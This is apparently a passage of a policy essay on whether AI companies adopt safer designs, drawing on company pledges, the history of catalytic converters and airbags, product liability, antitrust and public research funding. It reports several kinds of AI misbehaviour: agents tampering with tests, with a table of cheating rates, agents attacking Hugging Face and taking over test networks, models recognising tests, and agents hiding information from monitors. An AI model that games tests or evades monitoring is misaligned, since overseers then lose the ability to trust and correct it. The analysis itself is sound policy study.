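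Anthropic had a lead when it held back Mythos Preview, so customers who could not buy the model had no better alternative. That lead did not last. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over its small, weakly defended test network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest network in tests with their safeguards switched off. Holding back a model that rivals can match would lose a company much more revenue and protect people less. The Mythos decision is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but weak evidence about what it would do if it were behind its rivals.

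### Whether reliability sells

Some restrictions make a product easier to sell. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which forces a model's answer into a format that the customer chooses, such as a form with fixed fields. As the model writes, the software blocks anything that would break the format. On OpenAI's test, training alone produced the right format in 93% of cases, and adding the restriction raised this to 100%. The lower rate was not reliable enough for businesses that feed the answers straight into other software. The first request in a new format takes longer, but customers had asked for the feature. It is only a modest safety measure, because an answer in the right format can still be false.

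Businesses have a similar reason to avoid agents that cheat, for example by tampering with tests. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in 2025, it advertised that the models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for several companies' agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

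| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three models with the lowest cheating rates come from the three leading companies. Customers may be paying for honest work, but these companies also have the most capable models, and a model that can do a task properly is less likely to cheat. Sales do not follow the ranking closely. Anthropic earned far more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, although Anthropic's current model cheats about five times as often as OpenAI's in these tests. That comparison is rough, because the sales came from earlier models and buyers did not yet have Gray Swan's figures.

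Now that the figures are public, they could provide a better test. If large customers move their agents to models that cheat less, at similar prices and capability, that would show that this kind of safety sells. It would be weak evidence that readable reasoning or identity checks would sell too, because cheating harms the customer, while many other dangers harm outsiders.

### The promises of September 2026

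On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei warned that AI agents acting on their own could take over the internet, perhaps within six months.

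*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists three steps that Amodei proposed. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into a wider agreement. He accepted that democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over China.

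A company gives up almost nothing by making an endorsement like this, and may even profit from it, because Congress was under pressure to act and the companies had an interest in shaping the rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for favourable regulation. Altman partly accepted the point, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

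Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Providing desks and laptops costs a company little, but the promise would become expensive if evaluators could delay a release or publish findings that the company disliked.

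The following month, OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff could talk to outsiders when it fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders do not have enough information to know who is right, but evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to speak to them.

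Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. That could be a large sacrifice, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its own share sale two months later. But the promise covered less than four months, and a company with heavy losses may have other reasons to wait. Before the September statements, OpenAI had also paused parts of its development of leading models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios. The pause was expensive because it left researchers and chips idle, but any company would need to investigate an accident like that.

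There is little sign that releases slowed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. The companies did not say how quickly they would otherwise have released models, so nobody can check whether they slowed down.

A delay would be convincing if a company held back a finished model for safety reasons and lost customers to a rival as a result. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If a one-month delay sent 5% of that to competitors, it would cost about $280 million. Anthropic could afford that loss, but it is probably too large for the company to accept just for good publicity.

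### What Anthropic removed from its scaling policy

Anthropic once made a promise that could have been far more expensive. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would pause the development of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on risk and plans for improving safety. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

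Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop on its own while competitors raced ahead. Polborn's model, in which only the least careful developer matters, supports his argument. But Anthropic also gave up a commitment that might have slowed its rivals, as commitments do in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

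Anthropic's 2023 promise was easy to keep while its models were too weak to trigger a pause, and the company withdrew it as a pause was becoming a serious possibility. Promises about future restraint should therefore be given little weight until a company has kept one to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, which led to its designation as a supply-chain risk, is stronger evidence of restraint than any of its published policies.

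### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares describes who could make it keep such promises. Fortune's analysis of the filing found that public shareholders have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's shares, elects a majority of the board. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost every other matter. The seven founders hold that share through a joint company and lose this control only if the number of founders in the company stays below three for 90 days.

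Investors could not force Anthropic to drop a costly safety measure or adopt a safer design. Those who objected to a costly measure could sell their shares, and a falling price would matter because Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and may need to raise more money for computing power.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal interest in profit without removing it. At the November valuation of $1.5 trillion, a founder with a 1% stake would have shares worth $15 billion and keep $3 billion after giving away the rest. The founders can also give the shares away without losing their votes.

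Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who choose a safer but less profitable product. But outsiders have little power to demand one, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

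The trust is therefore the main internal check on the founders. Its power to elect directors has no end date, though the company can amend the arrangement. The trust would face a real test if the founders wanted to release a model that evaluators considered unsafe while a rival was about to sell something similar. It would then have to decide whether to replace directors who approved the release.

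## Regulation, liability and competition law

AI companies hesitate to weaken their products mainly because customers could leave for a rival. A law that binds every rival removes most of that danger. Suppose a company earns 100 from its main model. If it alone switches to a safer but weaker one, many customers leave and it earns 60. If the law makes its rivals switch too, customers find nothing better elsewhere and the company earns 90. The law reduces its loss from 40 to 10, and the remaining loss comes from people who use AI less when it is weaker.

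Such a law also ends cannibalization, because a company that can no longer sell the old model has no old sales to protect. A law that only required companies to offer a safer model beside the main one would not end it, because they could set an unattractive price for the safer model and never advertise it.

The company would still rather have 100 than 90, so it has a reason to fight the law or ask for more time. American carmakers did both, first over exhaust fumes and then over airbags.

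### Cleaner exhaust by a deadline

By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. According to Live Science, carmakers began serious work on a mass-production version only after Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Act set limits that no existing technology could meet and let companies choose how to meet them, an approach that Equitable Growth (2016) calls technology-forcing regulation.

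New cars had to emit 90% less pollution by 1975, according to *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency. For carbon monoxide, that meant at most 3.4 grams per mile. A carmaker that broke the limits faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

In 1972 Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told Congress that fitting catalytic converters to all the company's 1975 models could conceivably cause "complete stoppage of the entire production". The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, which collects business warnings that turned out to be wrong and so isn't a fair sample of what companies said.

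The Act let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits by a year, and five manufacturers applied for the delay. The EPA refused, but an appeals court made it reconsider. The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) then granted the delay and set looser temporary limits, which were strictest in California. More delays followed when fuel prices rose. A 1975 entry in the Congressional Record describes officials weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the finances of an industry that made up 16% of the economy. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect around 1980 and 1981, and Congress permanently loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides.

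The temporary limits were still strict enough that most new American cars had converters in the 1975 model year, and production did not stop. Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999) reports that new vehicles were 97% cleaner by 1999 than in 1970, and Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026) now puts the figure at 99%. Converters also required unleaded gasoline, which helped remove lead from the air.

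The deadline worked even though the government did not enforce it. The fines may have been too large to be useful, since imposing them could have shut down the industry, which gave officials a strong reason not to. A smaller penalty that the government was willing to impose might have led to less delay.

### Twenty years of argument over airbags

The fight over airbags lasted longer. Albaum (2005) recounts it from the supporters' side in *Safety Sells*. He was an officer of a car insurer that backed airbags and a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which funded the book.

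Ford and General Motors helped develop airbags but later opposed any requirement to fit them. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and neither the company nor the government seriously tried to promote them. Regulators repeatedly rewrote and postponed a rule, the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to fit either driver's airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989. She promised, according to Automotive Fleet, to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts, but the states never met that condition.

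Albaum writes that airbags were feasible by the mid-1970s but did not spread until the early 1990s, and he blames carmakers' opposition for the delay. By then the news was full of people who had survived crashes, buyers wanted airbags, and carmakers began to compete over them. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks by 1998.

The government estimated that airbags had saved about 14,000 people in the United States by January 2004. They reduced drivers' deaths by 14%, though in 1984 regulators had expected a reduction of 20% to 40% in front-seat deaths. Airbags also killed people, including many children. Albaum's yearly figures for 1997 to 2002 add up to 158 deaths. The government's test required airbags to protect an unbelted adult in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so they inflated with enough force to kill a child sitting close to them. Carmakers had warned about this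 danger. Weaker airbags and a campaign to put children in the back seat helped reduce the deaths from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002.

Albaum thinks airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. In 1995, the economists Mannering and Winston disagreed. They thought consumer demand could have brought airbags in gradually, and they questioned whether safety regulation had much value. Albaum's argument is stronger, because buyers only learned that airbags worked after the rule had put them in enough cars. European buyers, whose governments never required airbags, began asking for them after hearing about the American experience.

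Carmakers needed much less pressure once buyers cared about safety. Side airbags spread without any rule requiring them, and when a regulator asked the industry for a safety standard in 1999, the industry produced one in little more than a year.

Temporary pressure may be enough to make companies adopt AI safety features that customers come to value, such as agents that do not cheat. These features are like airbags, which protect the people who pay for them. Features that protect outsiders are more like catalytic converters, which mostly benefit people other than the buyer and which governments still have to require after half a century.

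### What a limit on AI would need

Regulators could enforce the Clean Air Act's limits on car emissions because they could measure those emissions in grams per mile. AI has no agreed equivalent. OpenAI's score for monitorability is a start, but it depends on which model does the monitoring and which tasks the company chooses.

Companies can also design a product to meet a standard only when it is tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test, a practice American regulators exposed in 2015. An AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, so regulators would also need evidence from ordinary use.

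Another difficulty is that a law may not reach every competitor. The Clean Air Act covered every new car sold in the United States, including imports. An American AI law could do the same for models sold there, but customers abroad could switch to Chinese models, and anyone can download an open one. If the law covered the rivals that three-quarters of customers might switch to, the company in the example would keep about 83 of its 100, which is still much better than 60.

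### When a safer design makes the old one defective

Regulators set requirements in advance, while courts make a company pay after someone is hurt. Liability addresses the harm to outsiders that market prices leave out. In an earlier example, a safer design would spare outsiders 50 in damage, earn 25 in sales and cost 30. A company that had to pay for the damage its current model causes would gain 45 by switching. Even if the new sales only replaced sales of its current model, it would still gain 20.

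In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective must point to a reasonable alternative design that was feasible and would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts also weigh the alternative's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. Some states instead use, or also allow, a test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

A safer product that is less useful may not qualify as an alternative. In a 1990 case, a Missouri state trooper had died after a bullet hit his side, which his bulletproof vest did not cover. The manufacturer also sold a vest that wrapped around the body. A jury awarded the trooper's family $1.5 million, but a federal appeals court reversed the award because vests with more coverage were hotter and harder to move in, the buyer could see what the trooper's vest covered, and the manufacturer did not have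 to sell only the safest kind.

An AI company could argue in the same way that a weight-sparse model is a different product from ChatGPT, not a safer version of it. The argument weakens as the safety tax falls. If one company screens dangerous requests using about 1% more computing, a rival that does no screening will struggle to call screening impractical. For a more readable version of GPT-6 Astra, the argument would be weaker than for the weight-sparse model but stronger than for screening.

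The victim must also show that the alternative design would have prevented the injury. Readable reasoning prevents an injury only if a monitor notices the problem and someone acts in time. American courts also have not resolved whether AI software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims against Character.AI go ahead, but the case settled before trial.

These questions matter more since the Gilead ruling, under which Californians cannot sue a drug company for negligence over delaying a safer drug when the old one is not defective. But victims can use rivals' products and published work, as well as a company's own secret research, to prove that a better design was feasible, so an AI company gains limited protection by avoiding safety research.

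### Europe's new product liability rules

European law will soon make it easier for victims to claim compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and AI developers as manufacturers. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims as a result.

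Several provisions affect the choice of design:

- If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage too hard to prove, a court should presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive gives explaining the inner workings of an AI system as an example.
- A company remains responsible for defects that arise after a sale if they come from updates or learning under its control.
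- Warnings do not excuse a defective product, and member states cannot cap the damages.
- A company escapes liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. What the company itself happened to know does not count.

The first of these gives companies a reason to make models easier to interpret, since a company that can show why its model acted as it did has a better chance of defending itself. But courts can order a company to hand over relevant evidence. Records of a model's reasoning could then help the victim, so a company that expects them to be damaging may prefer not to have them.

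The directive also reduces the fear that launching a safer product will be treated as an admission that the earlier one was defective. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This protects a company that improves its model, but it also means that a victim cannot win solely by showing that a rival's model is safer.

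The largest gap is that only individuals can claim. They can do so only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used professionally. If an AI agent wrecked a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to rely on other laws. Models already on the market before the start date remain under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them.

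### Damage that no company could pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, the value investors put on Anthropic in November, has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. They would refuse to spend $5 billion a year to remove the risk, even though removing it would save everyone else more than that.

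One answer is to require AI companies to buy insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careful companies less and may insist on inspections. American nuclear plants have worked this way since 1957. Operators now carry $500 million of insurance per site and would all contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion after a serious accident. In return, the law limits what they owe to roughly that sum, so the public bears the risk of a costlier accident. AI insurers would have few past accidents on which to base prices. Insurance could encourage companies to prevent accidents costing billions, but it could not cover one costing $10 trillion, because the companies that insure other insurers hold less than $1 trillion between them.

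Another answer is to charge companies for near misses, since a catastrophe could cost more than they have. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose an agent breaks into a network and does $1 million of damage, and 1 in 10,000 such break-ins would cause $1 trillion in harm beyond what the company could pay. A court would add $100 million to the award to cover that risk.

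Judges would have to estimate that 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows how to do so reliably. The award would also be 100 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be constitutional. Congress would probably have to change the law, and the courts might still object. For the very largest risks, requirements that apply before an accident look more promising than payments afterward.

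### Opening up an incumbent's patents and network

Competition law is better suited to dealing with shelving, because it can take away an incumbent's power to keep others from using an invention. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without charge, including those unrelated to telephones. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on these patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies. In their 2017 draft, they estimated a 17% increase in inventions building on the AT&T patents, mostly from young and small companies.

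The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. AT&T still ran the network and made most of the equipment for it, so a newcomer with a better telephone device could legally use the patents but had almost no one to sell to.

That began to change in 1968, when the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AT&T could not forbid devices that did no harm to the network. The case concerned the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone system by passing sound to and from an ordinary handset placed on it. Thomas Carter had sold about 3,500 of them, and AT&T had told customers that using one broke the rules. After the ruling, AT&T required customers to rent a protective connector from it. The commission replaced that requirement in the late 1970s with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, and cheap answering machines and modems followed.

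Opening patents would change little in AI, where OpenAI has already published its method for sparse models. A rule like the one for the Carterfone could do more, for example by requiring companies to let approved outside tools read a model's internal activity, so that a customer could choose a monitor from a firm like Goodfire. AI companies would object that this could expose their secrets or help thieves copy the model. That risk is more serious than any the Carterfone posed, but AT&T's connector shows how a company can use a genuine technical concern to keep control.

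Merger control can stop an incumbent from buying a safer design to suppress it. In 2017, more than three years after Questcor bought the rights to the drug Synacthen, the Federal Trade Commission obtained a settlement in which Questcor's new owner paid $100 million and agreed to license the drug to another company.

AI companies often hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the company, which can keep the deal out of the usual merger review. But in 2024 the British competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, counted as a merger, though it found no harm to competition. A safety start-up with no product on sale would be a hard case for regulators, because its loss might not affect prices or choice for years.

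### Agreements to be safer and agreements not to be

Several AI researchers want the leading companies to promise each other that they will avoid unreadable designs. In the worked example, such a promise would have the same effect as a law. But agreements between rivals about what they will sell can violate competition law, and a public safety purpose does not automatically excuse them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

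The suspicion has good grounds. The American carmakers allegedly agreed to go slowly on smog devices, and a European case from 2021 is clearer because the companies admitted colluding. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and told each other that none of them would try to do better than the legal minimum. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million but spared Daimler because it had reported the others.

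If AI companies agreed that every model's reasoning must be at least as readable as some standard, each could still compete to make its model's reasoning more readable. The diesel agreement set a maximum, which prevented that kind of competition. Even a minimum has drawbacks for customers, though, because it rules out some faster or cheaper models, and companies might use the talks to coordinate prices or release dates.

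Companies could reduce the legal risk by developing the standard in public with customers and outside experts, and by asking the authorities for their view first. A law that permitted or required the agreement would reduce the risk further, and one that required it would also bind companies that refused to join.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended, drawing on work by Korbak and colleagues, that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability tools are as informative as that reasoning. The recommendation is not binding, and other considerations can override it. If OpenAI did use recurrent depth in Astra to save computing, it did not clearly go against the recommendation, because the saving meant that all else was not equal.

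### What AI law requires in late 2026

American federal policy concentrates on testing. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a secret process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order describes this as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licence requirement.

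In practice, companies have had less choice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a full release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing without rules. The Center opposes the administration, but its account fits what OpenAI said at the time. Just Security notes that a mandatory system would need authority from Congress.

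*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the detailed framework was finished in August, but in October it was still unpublished and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The order's tests concern hacking ability, so a model with unreadable reasoning could pass them as easily as any other.

California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require large developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also replace differing state requirements with national ones. An earlier House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group told Roll Call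 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. It is also discussing an industry standards body with Anthropic and Google that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis proposed modelling it on the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. That body answers to a government agency and has legal powers to punish its members, which a voluntary group of AI companies would lack. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies'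 behavior" without other measures, such as a duty to fix what they find.

The European Union comes closest to regulating design. Its AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them and interpret their output. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most powerful general models must already assess and reduce serious risks, but they can choose how.

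No law in force in the United States or the EU requires a leading AI company to build interpretable models or to keep their reasoning readable. The EU's watermark requirement is a design rule, but it covers a much narrower problem. The other current rules mostly require testing, planning and disclosure.

### Disclosing how much a model can think unseen

Disclosure could still make a later limit possible. A week after OpenAI released Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies report each design's "opaque serial depth", roughly how many steps in a row it can compute before it must write something people can read.

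A company could state the figure as a multiple of the depth of a public model, which would reveal little about how its own model works. Jakub Pachocki gave such a figure for Astra, but outsiders could not check it. Under Redwood's proposal, an independent evaluator would check the figure by interviewing employees, who could also report confidentially that it was false. The reports would include unreleased prototypes as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, because a company can drop an unreadable design more easily before it has built a product on it.

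Depth alone would miss some problems. For example, AI agents might pass information to each other in a form that people cannot read, and doing so may add little depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to test whether models can hide misbehaviour from a monitor, let outside experts repeat the tests, and publish how they trade off performance against monitorability.

Rivals could use these figures to check on each other, and lawmakers could turn them into a limit, which would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to be transparent. A strict limit on depth might do too little, since OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to greater capability. It could also forbid designs that remain monitorable, such as DiffusionGemma. A standard for how often monitors must catch misbehaviour would avoid both problems, if regulators could find a test that models do not recognise as a test.

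### Whether rules protect the companies they restrain

Established companies can often afford regulation more easily than newcomers. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would bring in enough revenue to cover them in a few hours, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half of it on them. A rule that solves the problem of business stealing could therefore make cannibalization worse by keeping out the firms with no old product to protect.

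The American testing framework shows how this can happen without being written into law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Newcomers can hardly design models to meet requirements they have never seen. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework.

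The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by setting stricter requirements for large developers than for small ones. That works as long as small developers cannot build equally dangerous models, which becomes less certain each year as the cost of AI falls. Patents are another risk, because a rule that only one company's technology can satisfy gives that company a monopoly. Other saw makers raised this complaint about SawStop.

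Regulation can also bring new companies into an industry. The Clean Air Act let carmakers choose how to clean their exhaust, and outside suppliers such as Corning, a glass and ceramics company, built large businesses making parts for catalytic converters. Albaum writes that the airbag industry arose largely because companies expected a government standard. Guide Labs could benefit similarly if a law required AI systems to trace their answers to understandable concepts. Its model already does this, so its larger competitors would have to catch up or buy the technology.

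## Public money, philanthropy and large buyers

Guide Labs is a business, so it needs customers or a helpful law before it can profit from its design. A government or a charity has no AI sales to lose and does not need a profit. It can pay researchers to develop a safer design that established companies would turn down, or promise to buy the finished product.

The best-known attempt is LawZero, a nonprofit founded in Montreal in June 2025 by Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own.

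### How Scientist AI would work

Today's chatbots first learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. Human writing is full of drives such as self-preservation, and a system rewarded for approval may learn to flatter or deceive.

Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text as an ordinary model, but in a different way. Suppose a thousand web pages say that a certain herb cures migraines. An ordinary model learns to write similar sentences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first turning each page into a record that a particular person made this claim on a particular date, which is true even if the herb does nothing. One component, the Explainer, would then propose explanations for the pages in ordinary sentences,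 such as that the herb works or that the pages came from an advertising campaign. Another, the Predictor, would estimate how likely each explanation is to be true.

Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Companies often reward an agent for results, such as a program that passes its tests. The Predictor's score would depend only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, so influencing people would not raise that score. Separate software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and block the answer or action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

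Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their upper limit on the probability is the share of dangerous models among all possible models with a similar score, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one in a billion models were dangerous and training made them at most 1,000 times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, but Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which few models would give by accident.

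The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe what the rewritten training data must look like but give no finished method for producing it. By late 2026 LawZero had published this argument, proposed experiments and smaller research papers, but apparently no model that customers could compare with Claude or ChatGPT.

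LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million). LawZero plans to open a Berlin office and set up its own computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

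### Too weak, or too easy to turn into an agent

A system that only gives advice may be too weak to compete with agents, because a business that carries out excellent advice by hand would be slower than a rival whose agents do the work.

Bengio answered this objection in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He said companies could soon use the Predictor to check their existing agents, since stopping a harmful action only requires predicting the harm. Later, he said, LawZero could build an agent from it. Software would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then take the action with the highest likelihood. Bengio said similar mathematical guarantees would apply to this agent, but the paper he published in July does not cover agents.

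If LawZero can build an agent this way, so can people who care less about safety. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move, and a user could likewise turn a good Predictor into an agent and leave out the safety check. Even an honest answer might be dangerous. *Some thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the steps in the answer might include building an agent to do it. Bengio acknowledges that people could remove the safeguards, which is one reason he also wants international agreements.

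Scientist AI has better commercial prospects as a check on other companies' agents than as a replacement for them. A leading company could buy such a check without losing sales, and the check might make the company's agents easier to sell.

Wiblin also asked why AI companies were not investing in the design if, as Bengio suggests, it might be more capable than theirs. Bengio replied that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin added that a leading company could fall behind its main rival if it moved 20% of its staff to an unproven design, while a company already losing would have more reason to gamble. That is plausible, but companies may also doubt that the design will work.

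### Britain's programmes

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme running from 2024 to 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show that AI could safely run something like a power grid if a "gatekeeper" first checked mathematically that the AI's plans met a safety standard. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only after passing such checks.

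In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading companies' models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The agency moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of industrial projects so that it could concentrate on cybersecurity. Ammann, the new director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a statement of the programme's aims, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026.

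The programme's results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who manage drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The proof tools may be more valuable. ARIA plans to release them for anyone to use, and AI companies could train their own models with them. The programme set out to change how the world deploys AI, but it now mostly builds tools that would make the leading companies' models more useful. LawZero could face pressure to make a similar shift if ordinary models improve faster than its researchers can work.

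Britain also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. The project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round and chose 60 projects, which it announced in February 2026. Even if those 60 had used the whole fund, the average grant would be only £450,000. It is too early to judge the results.

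### How far the money goes

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, when the company was much smaller than it is now. The table shows how long each budget would have paid for that computing. For comparison, the table includes Advanced Machine Intelligence, a start-up that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded to build a different kind of AI, but not mainly a safer one. The start-up raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

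| Budget | Sum | Approximate US dollars | Days of OpenAI's 2024 computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | $215 million | 11 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $80 million | 4 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | $36 million | 2 |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion | 54 |

The gap is wider now. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $17 billion in total in the first half of 2026, or $94 million a day. If half of that went on computing, LawZero's new grant would cover less than five days of Anthropic's computing. LeCun's start-up shows that investors will fund an unproven design if they expect it to beat existing products.

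### How large a demonstration has to be

Researchers can change what a leading company builds without matching its budget. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer with a translation model that took three and a half days to train on eight chips. Within about a year, OpenAI was building language models on the transformer design because the design promised better results for less computing.

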